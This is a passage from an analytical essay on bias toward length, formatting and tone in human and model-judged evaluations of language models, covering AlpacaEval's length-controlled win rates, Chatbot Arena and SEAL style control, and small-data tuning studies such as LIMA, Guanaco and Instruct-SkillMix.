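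The researchers did not prefer longer answers when the other measured features were held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the length difference lowered an answer's chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points, while citing a wider variety of sources raised it by 1.8. Two of the model judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers on the same pairs. Adding a length warning to the judges' instructions left at least 97% of their decisions unchanged.

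This result is encouraging but limited as evidence about tuned models, because it mainly concerns longer and shorter answers from the same models. The regression of Hou and colleagues includes a separate term for each model that wrote answers, and that term absorbs any advantage a model gets from always writing at length. The result therefore cannot rule out a benefit to a model with a consistently long-winded style. Voters also may not have opened the sources available to them.

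*OmniScientist* (2025), by contrast, reports that literature reviews with more citations consistently received higher preference scores. That preference could be partly justified, since a review with five references may well be too thin.

Clear guidelines seem to help people who are not specialists. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, paid data workers given a detailed rubric with examples strongly penalised missing information and even subtle factual errors, which two model judges tended to overlook. But the quality of crowd work varies widely. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a simple attention check on longer texts, despite screening, pilot rounds and a bonus for passing.

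### Why agreement does not rule out bias

Zhou and colleagues measured how often LIMA's judges agreed on 50 randomly chosen pairs of answers. Two judges scored one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and nothing if they chose opposite winners. Agreement was 82% among crowd workers, 81% between crowd workers and the LIMA authors, and 78% among the authors. GPT-4 had 78% agreement with the crowd workers and 79% with the authors. With 50 pairs, the standard error is up to about six points, so these figures are effectively the same.

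Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is on a par with human annotators. That is reasonable as a claim about consistency, but a shared preference for style would produce the same agreement rates. Suppose one answer in each pair is better formatted, and two judges ignore the content and independently pick that answer 88% of the time. Both pick it on 77.4% of pairs and both pick the other on 1.4%, so they agree on about 79% of pairs. Two careful readers could reach the same figure by recognising the better answer, so we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether judges are responding to style or content.

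Fluent, confident answers may have misled raters of the imitation models. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', and neither set of ratings showed that the models had failed to gain knowledge or problem-solving ability. Gudibande and colleagues note that model judges may reproduce human biases.

Agreement also depends on the measure and the raters. Wu and Aji used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached 0.51 with each other, while every pairing that involved people was between 0.08 and 0.14. Wu and Aji kept ties and inconsistent verdicts, which some studies drop before reporting high agreement. OpenAI's o3, the best model judge that Zhao and colleagues tested on SciArena, matched only 65.1% of the researchers' votes.

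### Asking about clarity and accuracy separately

Readers have good reasons to value structure and detail. The imitation models were much better than their base models at following instructions and staying on task. In Wu and Aji's study, 100 words of correct advice were usually more helpful than 50. The instructions to the model judges also included level of detail as a criterion, so a judge that prefers the longer of two correct answers may be doing what the researchers asked.

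The difficulty arises because a rater who gives a single verdict can trade accuracy for presentation without anyone knowing. Wu and Aji therefore collected new ratings with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4's ratings changed a lot. In its overall ratings, the long correct answer had led the short correct one by 386 points, but on accuracy it led by only 42. The short correct answer also moved well ahead of the long answer with several minor errors, by 1158 to 993.

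The same change did little for crowd workers. When rating accuracy alone, they still gave the correct short answer 963 and the long answer with several minor errors 1036. Hosking and colleagues also found that one flaw affected ratings on unrelated criteria. Their workers had been asked to judge each criterion separately, but they marked answers to the wrong prompt as less factual and more self-contradictory, although a mismatched prompt has no bearing on either.

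Rating instructions can separate accuracy from style only if raters can follow them. A sound procedure would define accuracy as factual correctness regardless of tone or length, give raters sources and enough paid time to use them, and have raters identify each false claim before they give an overall preference. The order matters because when Hosking and colleagues had workers look for errors first, the workers' overall scores tracked those errors more closely. A separate helpfulness rating could then credit clear steps and useful detail.

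LIMA did not ask its raters about accuracy. It asked them to imagine needing help from a super-intelligent assistant and to choose the answer that served them better, and it gave GPT-4 the same instructions. This question suits an invitation or a comedy sketch, where there are few facts to get wrong, but on factual prompts a false answer could win on presentation. In one of LIMA's published sample dialogues, a fluent story about Apollo 11 has Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong. Neither this one error nor the preference percentages show how often LIMA made such errors. Votes on public leaderboards, and the 425 human preferences that later researchers collected for a model tuned on long answers, need the same scrutiny.

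## Length-controlled win rates

Crowd workers and many model judges favour longer answers, so collecting more verdicts will not remove this bias. Researchers can instead estimate how much length contributed to the verdicts they already have. Dubois and colleagues do this for AlpacaEval, using the existing verdicts to predict what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

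### Length as a mediator

Tuning changes the length of a model's answers, which in turn changes how often a judge prefers them. Length is therefore a mediator, a step on a causal path from the model to the verdict. Dubois and colleagues separate the indirect effect through length from the model's direct effect, which represents answer quality, and report only the direct effect.

The correction removes more than length bias, because it takes away credit for useful detail along with any reward for padding. When a model writes less than its opponent, the correction gives it credit for content it never supplied. Most small tuned models are in this position on AlpacaEval 2.0, because their opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, writes about 2,050 characters per answer.

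### The regression

A logistic regression adds up several terms and turns the sum into a probability with the function logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A sum of zero gives 50%, a positive sum gives more and a negative sum gives less. Dubois and colleagues predict q, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, from three terms, for the model, the length and the instruction:

q = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_mb × tanh((len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

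| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m, b | The tested model and the baseline, which is the fixed opponent |
| x | The instruction |
| z_m, z_b | The two models' answers to x |
| θ_m, θ_b | Each model's general strength |
| len | The length of an answer |
| s | The standard deviation of the length difference between the two models |
| φ_mb | How strongly length differences affect the verdicts for this pair of models |
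| γ_x | How difficult instruction x is for the baseline |
| ψ_m, ψ_b | How much each model's chances depend on that difficulty |

The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1. The feature is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, 0.96 for one two standard deviations longer, and almost 1 beyond that, so extra length matters less once an answer is already much longer. The instruction term accounts for GPT-4 Turbo being better at some tasks than others, and including it makes the other estimates more precise.

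If the two answers have the same length, the length difference is zero, tanh(0) is zero, and the whole length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is what remains, averaged over the 805 instructions:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

A length-controlled win rate behaves like an ordinary win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if it scores 30% against an opponent, the opponent scores 70% against it.

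Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate γ for every instruction from the verdicts on all leaderboard models, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1. They then keep those values and estimate the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

### A worked case

Suppose a model is weaker than its opponent, with a model term of −0.8. On one prompt, its answer is one standard deviation longer and the instruction term is zero. With φ = 0.79, the length term is 0.79 × 0.76, or about +0.6.

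The sum is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, and logistic(−0.2) is 45%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.8 and the probability is 31%. The regression attributes the 14-point difference to length, so the contest is less close than it looks from the raw figure.

### Asking for shorter or longer answers

A good correction should give a model roughly the same score however wordy its prompt makes it. Dubois and colleagues tested this by giving the same set of prompts to GPT-4 Turbo and five other models. Across these prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

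| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
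| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

They measure sensitivity to the prompt as the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the average score, and the correction reduced it from 25% to 10%. The improvement is uneven. After the correction, Mixtral's score hardly varies across prompts, while the scores of GPT-4 (June 2023) and Claude 2.1 each still vary by about 12 points. The score of Alpaca-7B, the only cheaply tuned model in the table, varies slightly more in relative terms than before.

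A perfectly stable score would be suspicious, however, if the short answers really were worse.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues also compared the corrected scores with Chatbot Arena, where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is 1 when both lists put the models in the same order, rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the corrected one. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave p = 0.07, so the improvement is just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

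LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reported a lower correlation of 0.908 for the corrected scores of 20 top models, about the same as MT-Bench's 0.913. Strong models perform similarly and are therefore harder to rank, which may explain much of the drop in correlation. LMSYS was also presenting its own benchmark, which did better than both.

Agreement with Arena voters is an imperfect test, because the voters may favour length themselves. Dubois and colleagues call the site a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may focus more on surface features than on factual accuracy. If voters valued length as much as GPT-4 Turbo does, removing the effect of length should have lowered the correlation. The correlation rose, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gives length more weight than voters do, but the voters' own preference for length could still be a bias.

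The correction mostly helped commercial models, whose answers are often shorter. GPT-4 (June 2023) rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The biggest losses in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. One, a Mistral model from Snorkel whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

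### Why the length coefficient needs a penalty

Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. Someone could take GPT-4's answers, keep the ones that were much better than the opponent's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The shortened answers would all lose, and the others would mostly win. The regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length.

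When Dubois and colleagues tried this, the correction raised the damaged answers' win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They therefore added a regularisation term that penalises large values of φ during fitting, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards. This reduced the inflated score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on the scores of models with undamaged answers.

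The penalty reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. A small model may produce a similar pattern by accident, for example if it writes two lines on questions it can't answer and several paragraphs on those it can. The regression would then attribute some of the model's poor performance on the questions it can't answer to brevity, and its corrected score would be too high.

The same experiments included two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate gives equal weight to the average win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer and the average on prompts where it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw rate by a logistic function of the average length difference.

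| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to prompts | Points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced version fails when one of its two groups is small. If a model gives the longer answer on only ten prompts, those ten verdicts make up half its score. Length normalisation does surprisingly well and is harder to game than the regression. But its result isn't a true win rate, because the scores of two opponents don't have to add up to 100%.

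### Guanaco and Alpaca

Guanaco is a family of LLaMA models from *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a way to tune large models with much less memory. The training data came from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of 161,443 messages. *QLoRA* kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation, which left 9,209 examples, so Guanaco counts as tuned on a small dataset.

Guanaco's best-known result is that its 65-billion-parameter version reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance. The 13B version reached 90.4% and the 7B version 87.0%. GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 prompts, each out of ten, and the percentage is Guanaco's total divided by ChatGPT's. The 65B version reached 96.7% with the answers shown in one order and 101.9% in the other, and the average has a 95% confidence interval of ±4.4 points.

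A ratio of scores can make models look closer than choosing directly between answers would. On the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answers to DaVinci003's 86.1% of the time and Guanaco-65B's answers to DaVinci003's 71.8% of the time, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *alpaca_eval* documentation. With 805 prompts, that gap is far too large to be chance. Guanaco's near-parity with ChatGPT therefore does not hold on a larger set of prompts, even before correcting for length. Tuning did not improve Guanaco's knowledge either, as the 65B version scored 62.2 on MMLU and its base model scored 63.4.

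On AlpacaEval 2.0, length control lowered Guanaco-13B's win rate from 3.5% to 3.0% and moved it down 12 places. Weak models at the bottom of the leaderboard have such similar scores that a small change can shift a model's rank a lot. The correction also raised the win rates of many models ranked near Guanaco, because they write short answers. Guanaco-7B lost seven places although its score stayed at 2.9%.

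The drop is also odd because Guanaco-13B's answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's on average (1,774 characters against 2,049). One explanation is that its answers vary a lot in length. When the chance of winning is low, a positive length term raises it more than an equally large negative one lowers it. A model term of −3.5 gives a 2.9% chance of winning, which becomes 7.6% with a length term of +1 and 1.1% with −1. A model with equal numbers of both would average 4.3%, so it would gain from length without writing more overall. Another possibility is that φ was negative for Guanaco, which would mean that its longer answers did worse.

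Length control raised the win rate of Alpaca-7B, whose answers average only 396 characters, from 2.6% to 5.9%. *SFTMix* (2024) reports a similar increase, from 4.9% to 10.3%, for Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model tuned on the same 52,000 Alpaca examples with a modified training method.

Length control thus puts a 7B model tuned on 52,000 examples ahead of a 13B model tuned on 9,209. In *QLoRA*, GPT-4 had given Guanaco-13B 90.4% and a 13B model tuned on Alpaca data 69.4%. The reversal fits the suspicion that Guanaco's longer answers raised its scores. But the models also differ in size and training method, and both lose almost every comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. Having the judge compare Guanaco directly with an Alpaca model would be more informative.

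### When a model is always shorter or longer

Alpaca's 5.9% is also uncertain because its answers are about a fifth as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. The two models probably wrote similar amounts on only a few prompts, so the regression has to extrapolate. Alpaca-7B might be unable to write 2,000 useful characters, and a longer answer would give it more chances to make mistakes.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues tests extrapolation at the other extreme. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to keep its answers within one of five length ranges and compared these answers with its ordinary ones, which average 364 words.

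| Requested length | Actual average | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 words | 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 words | 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 words | 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction works well in the first four rows, narrowing the range from 50 points to about 10. In the last row, the raw rate falls by only four points, but the corrected rate falls by 18. GPT-4 Turbo may well have padded the longest answers because it had to fill the space. Still, a model that beats its own ordinary answers two times out of three would not normally have a corrected win rate of 36%.

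Extrapolation could produce this result. If a model's answers are much longer on nearly every prompt, the tanh is almost always close to 1, and the verdicts determine only the sum of the model term and the length term. A sum of 0.7 gives a raw win rate of 67%. That sum could be a model term of −0.57 plus a length term of 1.27, which gives a corrected win rate of 36%, or 0.5 plus 0.2, which gives 62%. Both splits fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on a few unusual prompts and on the penalty for large values of φ.

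### Thousand-example models with length control

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, report length-controlled scores for several small training sets. They tuned the same base model, Mistral-7B-v0.2, on parts of the Alpaca data whose answers GPT-4 had rewritten, and on their own dataset. To build it, they had GPT-4 Turbo list the skills that users' requests call for, then write requests and answers that combined two random skills.

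| Training set | Examples | Length-controlled win rate | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, complete | 52,002 | 8.6% | −80.5 |
| Alpaca, random sample | 5,200 | 11.1% | −74.4 |
| Alpaca, longest answers | 5,000 | 8.9% | −62.6 |
| Alpaca, longest answers | 1,000 | 10.1% | −63.4 |
| Instruct-SkillMix | 1,000 | 38.3% | −30.7 |
| Instruct-SkillMix | 4,000 | 36.7% | −29.3 |

WildBench also uses a model judge to compare answers with a reference model's, and higher scores are better. Kaur and colleagues do not apply AlpacaEval's length correction to it.

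The four Alpaca scores on AlpacaEval are close enough that chance could explain most of the differences, since each has a standard error of about one point. Even so, they support the claim that a thousand Alpaca examples work at least as well as all 52,000 when length is controlled. Choosing the longest answers seems to matter less, because the model tuned on a random sample scores just as high on AlpacaEval. On WildBench, the models tuned on long answers lead that model by more than ten points, though length may explain part of the lead.

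The Instruct-SkillMix scores are much higher, and length accounts for little of them. The model tuned on 1,000 examples has a raw win rate of 42.5% and a length-controlled win rate of 38.3%. LLaMA-3-8B, tuned on 4,000 examples, reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.8%, above Claude 3 Opus (40.5%) and LLaMA-3.1-405B-Instruct (39.3%), which has about 50 times as many parameters.

I doubt this means the small model was as capable as those two. On WildBench it scored −36.9, well below Claude 3 Opus at −21.2. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the small model's training answers and is also the baseline and the judge on AlpacaEval, so the small model learned to write like the system that graded it. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that GPT-4 may favour models tuned on its own outputs. Length control does not remove any such advantage, or the effects of formatting and tone.

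Some evidence suggests that a judge's preference for its own style is modest. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large as the judge, the ranking of five models stayed the same, although the win rates changed. None of the five was a small-data model tuned on the judge's answers, so the test does not cover Instruct-SkillMix.

The LLaMA-3-8B result is more convincing as a comparison with Meta's tuned version of the same base model. Instruct-SkillMix beat Meta's version on length-controlled AlpacaEval (42.8% against 22.9%) and on WildBench (−36.9 against −46.3). Style may have contributed to both results, but not through length alone.

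For models tuned on LIMA's data, the evidence is weaker. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on Alpaca's 52,000. Both versions had a raw win rate of 2.74% on AlpacaEval 2.0, although the LIMA version's answers averaged 1,360 characters and the Alpaca version's 586. LIMA's data gave higher win rates than Alpaca's with two other base models, 5.64% against 3.90% with Llama-2-13B and 6.76% against 3.42% with Mistral-7B. The LIMA versions' answers were again two to three times as long.

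The averages are not enough to determine whether LIMA would still lead after length control. Both versions produce shorter outputs than GPT-4 Turbo, so the correction would probably raise both scores. The Alpaca version has the larger length gap, but the size of the correction also depends on φ, which differs between models. Guanaco-7B's outputs are almost exactly as long as those of the LIMA version of Llama-2-7B, and Guanaco-7B's score did not change under length control.

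### Matching the reference answer's length

Hu and colleagues object to correcting for length after the judge has seen answers of different lengths. In their view, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so a fair comparison should use answers of similar length. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, has GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares the tested model's answer with the reference from the same range.

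They also had 25 professionals and researchers with experience with language models vote on answers from three models. Each model had answered once with an instruction to be concise, once with one to be detailed, and once with a prompt that asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer. The values in the last two columns of the table should be close if the regression correctly predicts how a model would do at equal length.

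| Model and instruction | Human votes, ordinary references | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, detailed | 46.1% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
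| Llama-3-70B, detailed and logical | 53.5% | 42.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 45.5% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed and logical | 46.6% | 40.6% | 43.2% |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled rate with the votes on ordinary references, find large gaps, and conclude that the correction is unreliable. I don't think that comparison is fair. The voters also saw answers of different lengths, so their votes include the effect that the correction is meant to remove, and a length-controlled rate that matched them would have failed to remove it.

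The votes on matched references are a better standard, but the length-controlled rate differs from them too. It is between 1.5 and 9.5 points too low for the six sets of detailed answers. For the concise answers, it is too high by about 6 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 18 for Llama and 22 for Qwen. This pattern would appear if the regression removed some of the credit that long answers earned for useful content and gave short answers credit for content they lacked.

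However, the matching is too coarse to settle the question for concise answers, because references in the shortest range average 146 words, while a concise answer in that range may be only a sentence or two. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that writing a reference to a fixed length can change its quality, and that GPT-4 Turbo both writes the references and judges the answers.

Matching reference answers by length can still show how much of an improvement depends on length. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO made the answers about 40% longer. At 7B parameters, it raised the win rate by 4.7 points against ordinary references and 3.2 points against references of similar length. At 70B, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching.

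*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) instead writes a length limit into each AlpacaEval prompt, so keeping to the limit is part of the task. Other researchers have equalised the length of answers when the models generate them.

### Use in 2026

AlpacaEval no longer appears to rank the current leading models. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates the last official leaderboard update to 27 December 2024 and notes that the leaderboard includes no frontier models from 2026. Klu is a software vendor and a weak source for this, but the benchmark's age makes the claim plausible. Models are compared against GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, which most current models should beat easily.

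The benchmark has stayed in use longer in research on small training sets, where the models are still weak enough for it to tell them apart, but not all of this research controls for length. As late as November 2025, *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) used GPT-4 to compare models tuned on 1% to 25% of the Alpaca data against DaVinci003, the opponent from AlpacaEval's first version. It reports that the models consistently beat the official Alpaca model and that the win rate fell when more than 20% of the data was used. If these are raw win rates, as the set-up suggests, differences in answer length could account for part of both results.

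## Leaderboards that control for style

AlpacaEval corrects a model judge's verdicts for length. Chatbot Arena uses human voters, who are also swayed by length, and since August 2024 it has offered scores corrected for both length and formatting. Its voters ask their own questions and cast far more votes than the studies of crowd workers could collect, so the site is a good place to measure how strongly ordinary users respond to presentation.

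### From votes to scores

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compare two anonymous models' answers, can also call a tie or mark both as bad. They learn the models' names only after voting. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, announced the release of 100,000 votes, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduced another 140,000 from April to July 2025. (The site later became a company called LMArena and now goes by Arena.)

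A Bradley–Terry model turns these separate contests into one ranking. It is a logistic regression that gives every model a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

Fitting the regression means finding the strengths that best match the votes. Arena then rescales them to the range of Elo chess ratings.

Giving each model one score fixes the odds for every pair, which is a strong assumption. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, and votes between models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. They attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, which then decide the vote. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. But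 if the pattern extends to two tunings of one base model, such as LIMA and the Alpaca version it was tested against, their scores would understate the better model's lead.

### The style terms

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. It added four measurements to the regression: the length of each answer in tokens, and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The prediction becomes

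P(A beats B) = logistic[ (β_A − β_B) + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4 ]

where each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature and each γ is the weight that voters give it. The strengths β are then meant to describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20 tokens but give 20/60, or about 0.33. AlpacaEval's length feature would have the same value for both pairs. The fraction suits length better than formatting, because under the published formula one header against none gives the maximum of 1, the same as ten headers against none.

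A further step puts the features on a common scale. LMSYS writes only "normalize" in front of the fraction, but *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models by the same method, explains that the fractions are standardised over all battles. One unit of z is therefore one standard deviation, and the values 0.02 and 0.33 still have to be divided by that standard deviation.

| Feature | All four features in the regression | Formatting only | Length only |
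|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than the other has a logistic(0.249), or about 56%, chance of winning. At two standard deviations, the chance is 62%. One standard deviation of length equals about 43 points on the Elo scale. A lead of one standard deviation in lists raises the chance of winning from 50% to only 50.8%. An answer that leads by one standard deviation on all four features wins 58% of the time.

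The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, presumably because long answers contain more lists. A study that measured only formatting would have attributed to lists an effect that is mostly due to length. The small weights also match the two annotators in Soumik's study better than they match most of its model judges.

Estimates from other votes are similar but less precise. *RSI Arena* estimates a length weight of 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) in its first stage of voting and 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) in its second. Arena's 0.249 lies inside both intervals. LMArena also found that its style weights were fairly stable over time. The *Arena-Hard* paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), applied the same kind of regression to a model judge and again found that length was the strongest factor.

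### Which models moved

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts: before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
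| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

The top model stayed first after the leaderboard controlled for style. Before that, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, had shared 6th place. Afterward, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 4th, while GPT-4o-mini fell to 11th and Grok-2-mini to 18th.

LMArena explains that its leaderboard used to show only the best rank compatible with the uncertainty in the scores, which was one plus the number of models whose confidence interval lies entirely above the model's own. Grok-2-mini's original rank therefore means that only five models were clearly better, and its new rank means that 17 were. Where many models have similar scores, a model can drop a dozen places after losing a modest number of points, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much of the model's score came from style.

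Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 8th under the formatting control but only to 14th under the length control, although length has by far the largest weight. A feature that has little effect on a typical vote can still change a model's rank if nearly all of that model's answers are far from average on that feature. The formatting terms also absorb part of the effect of length when length is left out of the regression.

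### Tone and emoji

By 2025, newer models on the site seemed more expressive than older ones. That April, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative (dismissive, angry or sarcastic) to very positive (enthusiastic and cheerful).

| Tone | Weight, all features | Weight without length and formatting | Raw win rate against a neutral answer |
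|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54% |

Length kept almost all of its weight (0.238). Headers, lists and bold had weights of 0.029, 0.020 and 0.014, and emoji had almost none (−0.004). Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which writes in a more neutral tone, rose. Very negative answers did better than merely negative ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to users who ask the model to make fun of them.

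They read the win rates as a broad preference for emotional expression, though the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A 64% win rate for very positive answers over neutral ones looks large next to such small weights, for at least two possible reasons. The win rates ignore which models wrote the answers, so if newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, some wins credited to cheerfulness will be due to capability. The tone features may also be standardised like the rest, in which case a rare tone would have a small weight even if it makes a big difference to the few answers that have it.

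None of these features measures confidence. A calm, authoritative answer containing a false claim would count as neutral, so the control does not correct for the kind of error that Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed in authoritative answers.

### A second set of votes

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) is a leaderboard built from votes in Scale's own chat application. Mid-conversation, the application occasionally offers users two answers to their latest message, one from the model they are using and one from another model. The users are verified, 89% have been to college, and about 60% voted three times or fewer. Most of their prompts are everyday questions and small talk, while coding makes up 12.4% and reasoning 4%.

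An answer 2,000 tokens (several pages) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The remaining comparisons were ties. These are raw rates, so they also reflect anything else the longer answers did better. They aren't comparable to Arena's 56%, which is for a smaller difference in length and adjusts for the strength of the models.

Scale AI adds three style terms to its Bradley–Terry model, for length, the number of markdown elements and loading time.

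| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. The results for OpenAI's o3 support controlling for formatting, which alone moved the model from 9th to 5th. Its answers often reached Scale's application as plain text because the API did not consistently return markdown, so users who voted against them may have been reacting to a technical setting unrelated to what the model knows.

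Surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they took a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but also allows that a factor missing from the regression could explain the preference. If the slow answers came from models that reason before they reply, and the reasoning helped on some prompts, then the loading-time term partly measures quality. Controlling for loading time would then remove credit for better answers, and controlling for length could do the same.

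### What the regression can establish

LMSYS and Scale AI both observed votes without changing the answers, so neither can separate the effect of length from the effect of whatever accompanies it. For example, better models may also write longer answers. The regression partly corrects for this because its strength terms absorb constant differences between models, as in Hou and colleagues' analysis. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French arena Compar:IA, makes this point about its own style-controlled model. The length weight therefore depends on whether a model does better than usual on the prompts where it writes more than usual, compared with its opponent.

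But a model's longer answers may also be better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and more likely to be good. Style control would then remove some of the credit the model deserves, as AlpacaEval's correction can.

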